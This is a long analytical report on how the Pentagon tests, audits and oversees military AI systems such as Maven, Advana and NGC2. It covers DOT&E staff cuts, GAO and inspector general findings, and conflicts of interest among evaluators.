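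The rows for May add up to 89 instead of 126, presumably because the appendix omits units that the reorganisation abolished. The action officers, who assess individual programmes, work in the four warfare areas. These areas had one post for about every four programmes before the cuts, one for about every ten in June 2025 and one for about every six in January 2026, even though the list of programmes had shrunk. The land warfare area, which would normally handle Army command systems, fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five.

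The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Breaking Defense reported that DOT&E removed 90 programmes from a list of 173, but GAO's table shows 173 as the number left after the cuts. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported that the list fell from 251 to 152, apparently by counting the public lists. Staff told GAO that some programmes came off because they had ended or merged with others, and some because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Knowing how many were in each group would show how much scrutiny was lost.

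The remaining action officers told GAO that they had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the order stopped work on a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Reductions in secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes, a particular problem for programmes like Maven.

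GAO's staffing figures are solid. Its warning that troops may receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls rests on interviews with action officers. They know the work best, but they had just lost most of their colleagues and had reason to stress the damage. GAO does not name a system whose flaws were missed. That would be hard, because a flaw that nobody tests for is not recorded until something goes wrong.

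Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The 96 posts would account for only $24 million of that even at $250,000 each, so nearly all of the saving would have to come from contractors and other spending. The Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the reorganisation by May 2026, according to a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of the armed services committees sent to Hegseth in August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026)). The Pentagon gave GAO only technical comments on the report.

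Critics suspect another motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project, had partly triggered the order. A defender of the cuts told CNN that they were meant to remove redundancies and had nothing to do with Golden Dome. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the cuts affect a targeting programme the same way whatever the motive.

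The public can also see less of DOT&E's remaining work. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security, according to the watchdog group POGO. One statute requires an unclassified annual report, and another requires the department to post such reports online. The files were still at their old addresses in mid-August, and POGO has collected links to them. All the reports were unclassified, so the security argument is weak unless the concern is what an enemy could learn by reading them together. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) covers the demands from Congress for an explanation.

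### The case for speed

The risk of delay is a better argument for less testing than the savings. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) notes that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Programmes often blame problems found in testing for their delays. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which set the 30-day target for new models, is based on the idea that moving too slowly is a greater risk than fielding imperfect AI. A commander who waits a year for a tested tool spends that year using the old method, which also produces errors and stays in use without having to pass a test.

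Whether to test first depends on a few quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the product has a serious flaw, *b* its monthly benefit if it works, *c* the monthly harm if it doesn't, *t* the length of the test in months, and *d* the number of months it would take users to discover the flaw by themselves. If the test reliably finds the flaw, testing first is better when

*p* × *c* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *t*.

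Suppose one product in five has a serious flaw that users would need a year to notice. A two-month test before fielding is worthwhile if the monthly harm from a flawed product is more than two-thirds of the monthly benefit from a good one. For a 12-month test, the harm has to be more than four times the benefit. Advocates of faster fielding are right to object to slow tests, but their case against short ones is much weaker.

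The result also depends on *d*. A unit soon notices when software crashes, so it can safely discover that fault in use. Missed launchers and outdated records stay hidden much longer. Some staff reportedly relied on Maven for a check it didn't perform, and apparently found out only after the strike on the school in Minab. An office short of time should spend it testing for failures that users would not notice.

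GAO's December 2025 report advised testing earlier rather than less. It compared Pentagon policy with four practices of leading companies: involving testers from the start, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and getting continuous feedback from users. The policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which take most of the money, largely did not. According to GAO, programmes start with optimistic assumptions that testing reveals only years later, when they are expensive to correct.

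For a detection model, a tester who joined before the contract could point out that the operating conditions omit snow, or that the government has no right to a working copy, while the terms can still be changed, rather than only reporting the problem after delivery. However, testers who join early may be less willing to fail a product that meets requirements they helped to write. An agency can limit this by having different staff run the final test.

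The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren's letter says that the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026. In November 2025, Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for modern test facilities, simpler requirements and less test oversight. GAO did not assess the memorandum because it came out after the Pentagon had received the draft report.

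The January strategy's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute, presumably including the AI manual and any DOT&E decision to oversee a smaller programme. It can therefore waive nearly every testing rule that would apply to decision-support software, because the testing rules set by statute mostly concern ships, aircraft and missiles.

### How software reaches users untested

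The software pathway is exempt from the rules for major programmes, and the Pentagon has made it mandatory for software-intensive efforts. A programme on this pathway still needs a test strategy, but the programme office can carry it out without DOT&E unless DOT&E puts the programme on its list.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well the pathway deals with AI. They invented two programmes, one with AI and one with conventional software, and took both through the planning phase. They recorded whether the official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support at each point where officials would have to write a document or make a decision. The guidance covered modular development and cybersecurity well for both programmes. For the AI programme, guidance was weak or missing on the origin of training data, tracing a model's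 versions, when to retrain, and drift.

Lugo and Davis found that much of the missing advice exists in supplementary documents, such as the CDAO's test guidance, but the pathway's own paperwork does not require offices to use it. Its use therefore depends on the programme manager, and a busy one may produce a complete set of documents that never mention drift. They recommend an AI version of the pathway, with the controls written into the documents that programmes already have to produce.

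The study examines the content of the guidance, so it cannot show what programme offices do. It may also overstate the gap, because its list of 20 principal documents includes the Pentagon's general test instruction from 2020 but not DOT&E's AI manual, which covers access to training data, retesting and drift. But if two researchers who systematically collected the guidance left the manual off their list, a programme office could easily miss it too, which supports their main point.

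DOT&E can choose to oversee middle-tier programmes but rarely does. In February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing. Live-fire tests examine how weapons perform when fired at targets and how vehicles perform when fired upon.

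GAO did not report that any service had deliberately avoided testing. An innocent explanation is that an office that wants a product quickly will pick the quickest route, which has the fewest tests. Whatever the motive, Congress could require some oversight of these programmes, and GAO's covering letter suggests that it consider doing so (GAO).

Prototypes can reach users without an operational test. A company lends software to a unit for an exercise, the unit likes it, and a prototype agreement pays for the next exercise. When the unit deploys, it takes the software along, although no one has decided to field an untested system. Maven was in wide use before Feinberg told the department to make it a programme of record. An operational test at that stage can still find faults, but the commander who receives the report already depends on the software and has probably reassigned the staff who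 knew the old method.

Software that passed its operational test has the same problem once it is updated, because the test report soon describes a version that hardly anyone uses. A full operational test of each new language model is impractical. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the full test once a year, run a fixed set of graded scenarios on each new model, and tell commanders which models have been tested only on the scenarios.

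### The Army's intelligence system and Palantir

Two Army programmes show what happens when outsiders examine a system. The first, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), was supposed to merge intelligence from many sources for analysts, much as Maven does now. Traditional defence contractors built it under the Army's direction, but some units in Afghanistan asked for a rival product sold by Palantir instead.

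In 2012 the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the service's operational test agency, ran the operational test of DCGS-A and found serious problems with its reliability and its resistance to cyber attack. DOT&E also assessed the system unfavourably. The Army then dropped the part that handled top-secret material, and in December the Pentagon approved wider deployment of the rest. The test led the Army to fix or remove part of what failed, but it did not stop the programme.

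The same command had gathered the opinions of soldiers who used Palantir's software in Afghanistan. Its first report, in April 2012, was favourable and recommended more of the company's servers. The command withdrew that report and a month later issued a version without the recommendation. Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman who supported Palantir, accused the Army of protecting its own programme. The Army denied any wrongdoing.

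The withdrawn report was weaker evidence for Palantir than its supporters claimed. It relied largely on users' opinions, and soldiers who had asked for a product were likely to praise it. DCGS-A had gone through a harsh formal test with an opposing force, while Palantir's software had not. The Army could have tested both products by giving the same intelligence reports and questions to two similar groups of analysts, one using each product, and comparing their answers.

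The rewriting still gave readers less reason to trust the command's next report. The command answered to the leaders of the service that was buying DCGS-A, and the change favoured DCGS-A. An evaluator may have good reasons to correct a draft, for instance if a recommendation goes beyond the data. But without a published explanation and both versions to compare, readers could not tell whether the change was a correction or a favour to the programme.

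The dispute went to court in 2016, when Palantir sued over the Army's plan to pay a contractor to develop the next version of DCGS-A. A 1994 law requires agencies to find out whether commercial products, modified if necessary, could meet their needs before they commission something new. The Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had not properly done so, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the ruling in September 2018, but neither court decided whether Palantir's software was better.

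The Army then ran something close to the missing comparison. In 2018 it selected Palantir and Raytheon, a traditional defence contractor, to compete for the work, had soldiers try both products, and chose Palantir's the following year. However, the ruling pushes buyers towards finished commercial products, and market research is enough to satisfy the 1994 law. An official can meet the duty by reading the sellers' brochures and concluding that a commercial product would do, without running the product.

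### A prototype with a "very high" security risk

The second case is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the software and network that Army commanders are supposed to use in a large war. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes it as the longer-term of two efforts, the other being a set of nearer-term improvements called C2 Fix. In July 2025 the Army gave about $100 million to a team led by Anduril, a defence technology company, and including Palantir, to build a prototype for one division.

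In September an internal Army memo rated the prototype's security risk as very high, and the press obtained the memo the following month. According to the memo, the Army could not control which users saw which data, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Some applications had gone onto the system without a full security assessment.

The Army replied that its review process had worked, since it had found the problems early and the team was fixing them. Anduril called the memo an outdated picture of the programme. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These statements and the memo could all be true, because a prototype can be insecure in early September and much more secure by October, and a weakness in how partners share data need not lie in any one company's product.

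These claims also come from a buyer and two sellers, and they would be straightforward to check. The official who wrote the memo could repeat the checks on the current version, using the same criteria, and list which original findings remain open. The Army does not appear to have published such a list. It could reasonably withhold the details of open weaknesses, but an enemy would learn very little from the number of findings closed and the date of the recheck.

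The memo reflects well on the Army's process, because someone inside the service recorded an unwelcome result within about two months of the award. But it was a security review that did not test whether commanders using NGC2 made better or faster decisions, and a secure system could still show them an incorrect map.

NGC2 has no chapter in DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025, but that means little because the prototype was less than three months old when the fiscal year ended. The Army has since moved on to scaling up the network, and GAO called for better schedule and cost information to support that step in its August 2026 report. The results of an operational test would be much cheaper to act on before the scaling than afterwards, when several divisions will have handed in their old equipment.

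## What auditors and inspectors general can establish

An auditor would check a launcher detector by comparing the programme office's contract, test reports and invoices with what the rules required, rather than by running a field test. An audit finding usually has four parts: what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what harm followed or could follow. For the missile-launcher contract, an auditor might find that every new version needed a test, that the office had reports for only seven of 12 versions, that its only tester had left, and that troops were using untested software.

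Auditors can establish with near certainty facts such as whether a test report exists, but that does not show whether any of the 12 versions finds launchers. GAO and the inspectors general do most of the auditing of Pentagon AI. Their professional standards call for enough evidence to answer the question they chose. If the question is whether officials followed purchasing rules, they can answer it properly without running the software.

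### Maven's contracts

The Defense Department's inspector general has issued at least three reports on Project Maven, in 2019, 2022 and 2026, and only the one from 2022 is public. *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covers four contracts and one cooperative agreement, signed between September 2018 and February 2020. Three of the contracts went to ECS Federal and one to MORSE Corporation, and the agreement went to Carnegie Mellon University and its academic partners.

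The evaluators asked whether officials had monitored these contracts in accordance with purchasing rules, and concluded that they had. Officials met the contractors and reviewed the finances every week, and inspected the algorithms' performance in each round of testing and fielding. The evaluators' main criticism was that the Maven team had not formally written down its metrics and procedures, so that knowledge could be lost when staff left.

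Officials inspected performance by reviewing test reports and modelling results, then passed their conclusions to an Army representative, who kept a file. The evaluators confirmed that this happened but published no scores. They state in their appendix, "We did not use computer-processed data", so they did not analyse detection logs or score any output themselves. Their favourable verdict is therefore not evidence for or against the accuracy of Maven's detections.

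The evaluators list interviews with the Army's contracting command, the Army laboratory that helped to manage the contracts, and the Maven team, but none with the people who used the models. The chief of the Maven team, whose programme depended on the vendors, was also the technical monitor for every contract and judged whether the vendors had met the technical requirements.

The verdict can be true even if NGA officials were describing the same contracts when they told GAO that vague contracts had left them unable to hold Maven's early vendors to their deliverables. The contractors supplied the performance work statements for the four contracts. Officials can monitor a vague contract exactly as its terms require, and an evaluator who checks their work against those terms will find little wrong.

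Auditors can catch vague contracts if they look for them. In 2018 the same inspector general reported that the Defense Contract Management Agency had bought $56.4 million of IT services on contracts whose performance work statements were poorly defined or missing. Commanders would have learned more if auditors had checked whether any Maven contract contained a detection rate than they did from confirmation that the weekly meetings took place.

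The evaluators recommended that the Maven team write down its procedures, and closed that recommendation before publication because the team had produced a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide. They also recommended that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider whether other programmes should copy Maven's methods. The office agreed, and suggested that programmes and contractors could set specific performance criteria at the start of each development round, which for Maven lasted 90 days.

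Revising the criteria every 90 days would keep them up to date, but it would also give a struggling vendor regular chances to negotiate an easier pass mark. Anyone checking later could detect a lowered pass mark only if the team had kept each version of the criteria, so the complaint about undocumented metrics matters more than it first appears.

### The CDAO evaluation

In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* (2024) described an assessment of the CDAO that would cover its procurement, strategy and policy. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), published that November, left out procurement, though its full title still includes "Acquisition Process". The evaluators explained that strategy and policy needed attention first, and that they would consider evaluating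 the office's AI purchases later. The inspector general does not appear to have published such an evaluation since.

What remained of the audit mostly concerned overdue documents. The deputy secretary of defense had ordered a charter for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) by June 2022, but it was still a draft two years later, as was the plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy. More than 60 official documents still belonged to the four offices that the CDAO had replaced, and the new drafts dealt with only six of those documents. The CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about who was responsible for it.

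Late paperwork affects testing because someone has to be responsible for the testing rules. The evaluation also got results. According to Federal News Network, the CDAO submitted its finished plan shortly before the report came out and issued the charter the same month. But a charter gives a commander no evidence about whether the software works.

Another 2024 audit, of a team of technologists inside the CDAO called the Defense Digital Service, came closer to that question. DoD OIG recommended that the CDAO introduce formal after-action reviews to determine whether the team's projects had succeeded, which implies that the office had no formal way of knowing.

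### The classified evaluation of Maven

On 10 February 2026 the inspector general, which now signs its reports as the Department of War's, issued the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*. The report is classified, and little is public beyond its title, its date and the fact that one recommendation is open. The text of that recommendation is also classified. The title suggests that the evaluation covers the NGA's side of Maven, which includes the detection models, and not the Maven Smart System.

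A single recommendation could mean that the evaluators found little wrong or one very large problem. Eighteen days after the report, an American missile hit the school in Minab. Nothing public connects the report to the strike, but outsiders also cannot find out whether anyone had warned about Maven's data beforehand.

The inspector general could state at little risk whether the evaluators scored any software themselves and whether their recommendation concerned accuracy, data, staffing or record-keeping. The need for some public assurance is growing because the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to what the head of the CDAO told Defense One. No public audit appears to have examined how well Maven performs.

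### Advana's missing checks

Advana, run by the CDAO, is a Pentagon-wide store of data on logistics, readiness, finance and other business areas, with AI tools for analysing it. DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (May 2026) covers the connections that bring in its data. Advana drew on 437 systems, but the auditors left out 50 financial ones that accounting firms already audit.

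The CDAO had connected 78 of the remaining 387 systems without an agreement setting out who was responsible for ensuring that the data was accurate and complete. It had not set up its own checks on incoming data, and it did not automatically notify the owner of a source system when a transfer failed. The auditors also found that 26 of the 29 people who could change how the connections worked had access that their access forms did not support. Fourteen forms listed contractors whose access should have expired, in one case in May 2019, although the auditors did not check whether anyone had extended their access.

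The auditors tested 20 controls at the office and judged 15 effective, but that total overstates how well the office did. Ten of the controls require only a written policy and procedures, and the office passed all ten. It failed five of the ten that require more.

This audit came closer to examining the working system than the earlier ones did, but according to a footnote, the auditors did not check the accuracy of the data in the source systems or of anything Advana produced. They warned that bad data could mislead leaders, for example about munitions stocks, but reported no decision that had gone wrong. Staff of senior leaders could give only limited examples of leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data.

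In its published replies, the CDAO rejected four of the 12 recommendations and said it agreed with seven. Its answer to the remaining one is redacted. The auditors considered only two of the replies adequate. The news site MeriTalk reported that the CDAO did not agree with ten of the recommendations, which is more than the published replies show.

Some of the CDAO's objections are reasonable. More than 10,000 people can build connections to Advana by writing code, and the office argued that the federal security standard was written with a dozen or so administrators in mind. The auditors allowed for this, writing that the office can record that it is accepting the risk if a control costs too much.

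The office also rejected one of the cheapest recommendations, a banner warning users that the data might be inaccurate or incomplete. The official who replied acknowledged that the source systems contained such data, but argued that validating it was beyond Advana's scope. Palantir took a similar position on Maven's data after the Minab strike, to which Advana has no known connection. In both cases, users could easily believe that somebody had checked the records when the system's operator or seller thought that was another party's job. Auditors are well placed to determine who was responsible for checking the data, which software testing cannot do. In Advana's case, they decided that the platform's owner was responsible.

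In reply to the finding that 78 agreements were missing, the CDAO promised to revise its own documents so that a connection would no longer always require an agreement. The auditors objected that the federal standard would still require one. Auditors check compliance with existing rules, so an office that can rewrite a rule can comply without changing anything else. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board has that power over much broader rules.

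Hegseth has ordered the Pentagon to split Advana and build a new War Data Platform for warfighting and intelligence. The auditors began in July 2024, and the system they studied was due for replacement by the time they published. Because the new platform is meant to support military operations directly, whether it checks its incoming data will matter more than the 78 agreements.

On 29 June 2026 DoW OIG opened its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), which will determine the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports: the CDAO evaluation, the classified Maven evaluation, a classified report on language technology in the intelligence agencies, and two advisories on quantum technology. The Advana audit is not on the list. The follow-up should establish whether officials carried out the recommendations, although those in the two classified reports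 are not public. No results appear to be public yet.

### Ten projects and a questionnaire

GAO looked more widely in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. It asked ten parts of the department, including the NGA and the military services, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO's standard was "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach rests on six tenets from a 2021 memo, which encourage verification and real-time monitoring, among other things.

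Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their project in operations, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the other seven expected monitoring, and that nine of the ten organisations had set up or begun setting up oversight bodies.

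Any system used in war carries risks, and a team that has identified some has at least looked, so the answers from the six officials who reported risks are not necessarily worrying. The four who had identified none may have had safer projects or projects at an earlier stage, or may not have looked hard. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are harder to excuse, because a unit is unlikely to notice drift without it.

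In Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent complained that companies were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Testers need those details to keep their images separate from the vendor's. A Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the targeting work takes place.

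These findings all come from a questionnaire that officials answered in the summer of 2025. GAO did not test the ten systems, and it warned that the results do not generalise to the 378 AI projects the department had counted by February 2026. The survey shows that some projects have these gaps, but not how common they are. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three uncertain answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

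GAO's findings on the CDAO itself are firmer because they rest on staffing figures, meetings and dates. The Responsible AI Division, whose job includes building trust in AI through testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during its reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work across the department still has no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at four of the organisations told GAO that during that gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with.

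By April 2026, the CDAO had also completed only 35 of the 64 tasks (55 per cent) in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's target of 76 per cent by the end of fiscal 2025. More importantly, the CDAO counted finished tasks but had no metrics for whether projects were putting Responsible AI into practice, so it could have completed every task without knowing whether any system had become more reliable.

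Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction. That makes them harder to enforce. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also redefined Responsible AI, which GAO notes now means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The same strategy tells the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect missions. Those measurements would give auditors a much better yardstick if they are published.

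### What happened to the recommendations

GAO had warned about the same weaknesses before. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on strategy, found that the Pentagon's plans left out resources and risks, and that its inventory of AI projects excluded classified ones. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in June, GAO asked 13 companies how they buy AI, and it urged the Pentagon to write its own guidance. The law firm Crowell & Moring counts 31 factors that the companies consider, in five groups, one of which is testing and evaluating products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on the workforce, published in December, found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI staff. This April, agencies were still telling GAO that they lacked technical experts to judge bids.

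The table gives the latest published status of each set of recommendations, leaving out the Defense Digital Service audit.

| Report | What it covered | Recommendations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD OIG, January 2022 | Maven's contracts | 2 | One closed, one accepted |
| GAO, March 2022 | AI strategy and inventory | 7 | Six closed, one open until about April 2027 |
| GAO, June 2023 | Guidance on buying AI | 4 | All open in spring 2026 |
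| GAO, December 2023 | AI workforce | 3 | Two open, one partly addressed |
| DoD OIG, November 2024 | CDAO strategy and policy | 2 | One closed, one accepted |
| DoW OIG, February 2026 | NGA's integration of Maven | 1 | Open |
| DoW OIG, May 2026 | Advana's data connections | 12 | Two accepted, ten unresolved at publication |
| GAO, October 2026 | Responsible AI | 2 | Accepted, not carried out by 22 October |

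Eight of these 33 recommendations are known to be closed, though 15 of the 33 were made only this year. All eight called for documents, such as strategies, plans, procedures and a common vocabulary, rather than tests of software.

Auditors can close a recommendation even if the project it concerned did not succeed. In 2022 GAO asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The department produced a roadmap and later abandoned the platform for alternatives, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The inspector general's term "resolved" is even easier to misread because it means only that officials have agreed to act.

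Because recommendations are not binding, they can stay open for years. Under the oldest open one in the table, the Pentagon is supposed to define who does what when its organisations collaborate on AI. The department agreed in 2022 and now expects to finish in 2027. The Army, Navy and Air Force are meant to write their own guidance on buying AI after the department issues its own, so the department's delay has held up all three. In October GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on collaboration and the workforce. GAO probably turned to Congress because Congress can attach money and deadlines to such an order.

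The closure count understates the effect of audits, because officials often fix problems while the auditors are still there. In November 2021 the CDAO connected a logistics tool, one of the three systems the Advana auditors examined in detail, without an agreement. It signed one in October 2024, three months after the audit began. The Maven team wrote its procedures during the evaluation, and the Responsible AI council resumed meeting while GAO was studying it. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, since the CDAO was reorganising at the time. Even so, an auditor's request gives busy officials a reason to do work they could otherwise have postponed.

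Delay limits audits of AI more than audits of ships. The inspector general published its findings on Maven's contracts more than three years after the first contract began, enough time for about 13 of the team's 90-day development rounds. GAO's report came out 14 months after its questionnaire closed, and the Pentagon switched language-model vendors during that time. A finding about one version of a model would have been useless by the time the report came out. Findings about an office's practices stay useful longer. If an office did not test its updates last year, and its staff and rules have not changed, it is probably not testing them now.

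### How an audit could come closer to the software

In June 2021, GAO published a framework for auditing AI that covers data, governance, performance and monitoring. Most public audits of Pentagon AI deal with governance. The Advana auditors examined how data arrive, and GAO asked about monitoring in its questionnaire, but none of the public reports contains a measurement of how well a system performs.

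Auditors could do more without running tests themselves. They could trace each promise in a company's proposal through the contract, the test report and the decision to field the system. This would show which claims were left out of the contract and which were never tested. Inspectors general can demand documents, so a vendor's reluctance should not stop them from seeing a test report that the government holds.

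Software updates suit this method particularly well. If an auditor picks 59 updates at random from the release log and finds a test report dated before release for every one, the same arithmetic as for launchers gives 95 per cent confidence that the office tested more than 95 per cent of its updates before release. The check requires no images and takes perhaps a week.

Recalculating a score takes a little more skill but no new images. Suppose testers report that the software found 285 of 300 launchers, or 95 per cent, which would pass the example contract. The auditor applies the contract's overlap rule to the stored boxes and the government's labels, and finds that the testers excluded two image files as technical faults. If those files contained 15 more launchers, none of which the software found, the result is 285 of 315, or about 90 per cent, which would fail.

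Auditors can recalculate test results only if the acquisition office has kept its test images, labels and output, along with the software version and threshold used for each result.

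## Which evaluators can withstand sales pressure

An auditor who recalculates a score can catch a tester who left out an unfavourable file, but will find it much harder to catch one who chose easy images or who has worked with a vendor so long that a marginal result starts to look like a pass. How far to trust a result therefore depends partly on who ran the test, who paid the tester, and what would have happened to the tester if the product had failed.

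In 2019 or 2020, Maven's testers came under this kind of pressure and held out. A case study in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how a vendor delivered a new version of a detection model that troops were already using, and the new version did worse than the old one. Every earlier update had improved the scores, so the testers had reason to doubt their test. They repeated it with more data and got the same answer. The users needed the update immediately, and the Maven team could have assumed the test was wrong and fielded it, but the team held it back. The team later found that the vendor had lost several key data scientists, whose replacements knew the model less well and had not tested the new version enough. Users got the update after the vendor fixed and retrained the model and it passed another test.

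The National Academies conclude that agencies should check vendors' results in-house or through a disinterested third party. The case supports this advice, though the testers were not very independent. Their leader represented the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a non-profit research centre, but worked alongside the Maven team. It probably mattered more that the testers had data the vendor had never seen and that users could keep an older version while they waited. The account gives no scores and does not say how long the delay lasted. It may also be biased in Maven's favour, because the committee behind it included Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven.

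### How the pressure arrives

The crudest channel for sales pressure is a staged demonstration that its audience takes as proof. There is no public record of a company rigging a demonstration of decision-support AI. The best-documented case of staging is a 1984 missile-defence experiment, in which an Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead in space. Ten years later, GAO reported that the Army had heated the target and turned it side-on to make it easier for the interceptor's sensor to find. The Air Force's planning experiment of September 2025 had a mild version of the same problem, because the company with the best tool had cleaned and reformatted the briefing material for its software. The organisers disclosed this, so readers could discount the result.

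Vendors also quote results from tests they ran or paid for. Companies that sold models to Maven supplied their own scores, and the failed update shows what a vendor's testing can miss. Scale AI, which labels data and sells AI software to the Pentagon, advertises "independent testing" of its planning tools without naming the tester, so a buyer cannot tell who paid. A vendor that hosts the software can also change the version after the test without telling anyone.

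Some evaluators also sell other things to the customers they advise. MORSE Corp held one of Maven's four early contracts, although the public version of DoD OIG's report omits what the contract bought. In August 2022 the Army awarded MORSE $44.9 million to test AI algorithms (SAM Daily, 2022). The company had already won a place on a Pentagon programme, worth up to $241 million, to prepare data for AI (Defense News, *Pentagon taps LMI for AI data deal*, 2022). Its contract with the Army Test and Evaluation Command, worth up to $66.7 million, includes building the command's shared store of test data (HigherGov). In a presentation to an intelligence research agency, MORSE listed testing AI alongside deploying language models on isolated networks. The Army could therefore hire MORSE to judge a competitor's software while MORSE hopes to sell the Army its own.

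No public evidence suggests that MORSE has ever distorted a test result, but in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle Justice Department allegations about its cybersecurity. According to the department, MORSE had rated its own compliance at 104 out of 110, a consultant MORSE hired later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct the score it had given the government. The case did not involve AI, but it illustrates why buyers should not accept self-assessments, even from professional testers.

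Licence terms can keep bad results from becoming public. Oracle's database licences, for instance, have long barred customers from disclosing benchmark results without the company's consent. No decision-support contract with such a term is public, but very few of these contracts are public at all. Classification similarly limits what outsiders learn, but has a better justification.

Staff also move between buyers and sellers. Mike Gallagher chaired the House subcommittee that oversees the Pentagon's information technology, left Congress in April 2024 and became head of Palantir's defence business that summer. The move was legal, and Gallagher had been an overseer, not a tester. There is no public case of a tester joining a company whose decision-support software they had scored. Jane Pinelis, whose career is the best documented in the field, stayed on the government's side. She advised DOT&E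 from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, then led Maven's testing for Johns Hopkins, and later ran AI testing at the Pentagon's AI centre and AI assurance at the CDAO. She took Maven's methods with her, which was good for the Pentagon but also suggests that few people had the experience.

The buyer can put more pressure on evaluators than any seller. The National Academies report that Maven had no formal performance requirements, so acceptance depended mainly on the Maven team and the users agreeing that a model worked well enough. Because the team needed a success and the users wanted the tool, their judgment could be honest and still too generous. Some contracts may not require any tests. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the researcher Heidy Khlaaf argues that the Pentagon's projects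 with commercial language models badly need the tests and risk assessments that research and experimental contracts can omit.

Sales pressure does damage even if it changes only some verdicts. Suppose one product in five has a serious flaw, and a strict tester and a pliable one both pass every sound product. The strict tester also passes one in 20 of the flawed products, while the pliable one passes half. Out of 100 products, the strict tester passes 81, one of them flawed, and the pliable tester passes 90, ten of them flawed. An outsider would need to see more than 200 verdicts from each tester to be reasonably sure of telling them apart by their pass rates. Sending both testers a product with a known flaw would be quicker. Programme offices can check their operators in the same way, by planting mistakes.

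### Testers for hire

American rules address testers who have something to sell. In its decisions on bid protests, GAO distinguishes three conflicts of interest. A company may gain inside information under one contract that helps it win another, write the ground rules for a competition it then enters, or have to judge its own or a rival's work. Contracting officers must avoid or limit these conflicts, for example by making the company separate its testing staff from its sales staff, unless a senior official waives the requirement.

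The law on operational testing is stricter. A contractor that helped to develop, produce or test a system may not set the criteria for that system's operational test, unless its only earlier role was testing for the government. The ban applies only to that particular system, so it does not stop a company from evaluating a competitor's. Other transaction agreements also fall outside the ordinary procurement rules on conflicts of interest, so an office that hires a tester through one has to write its own protections.

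In February 2022 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which soon became part of the CDAO, announced purchase agreements with 79 companies for AI testing. Noblis' *JAIC Factsheet* (2023) offers the armed services "independent testing and evaluation" through one of these agreements, which expires in February 2027. It gives a ceiling of $249 million, presumably for the whole scheme, since the centre put each agreement at up to $15 million. CalypsoAI, one of Noblis' two partners, also sold AI security software.

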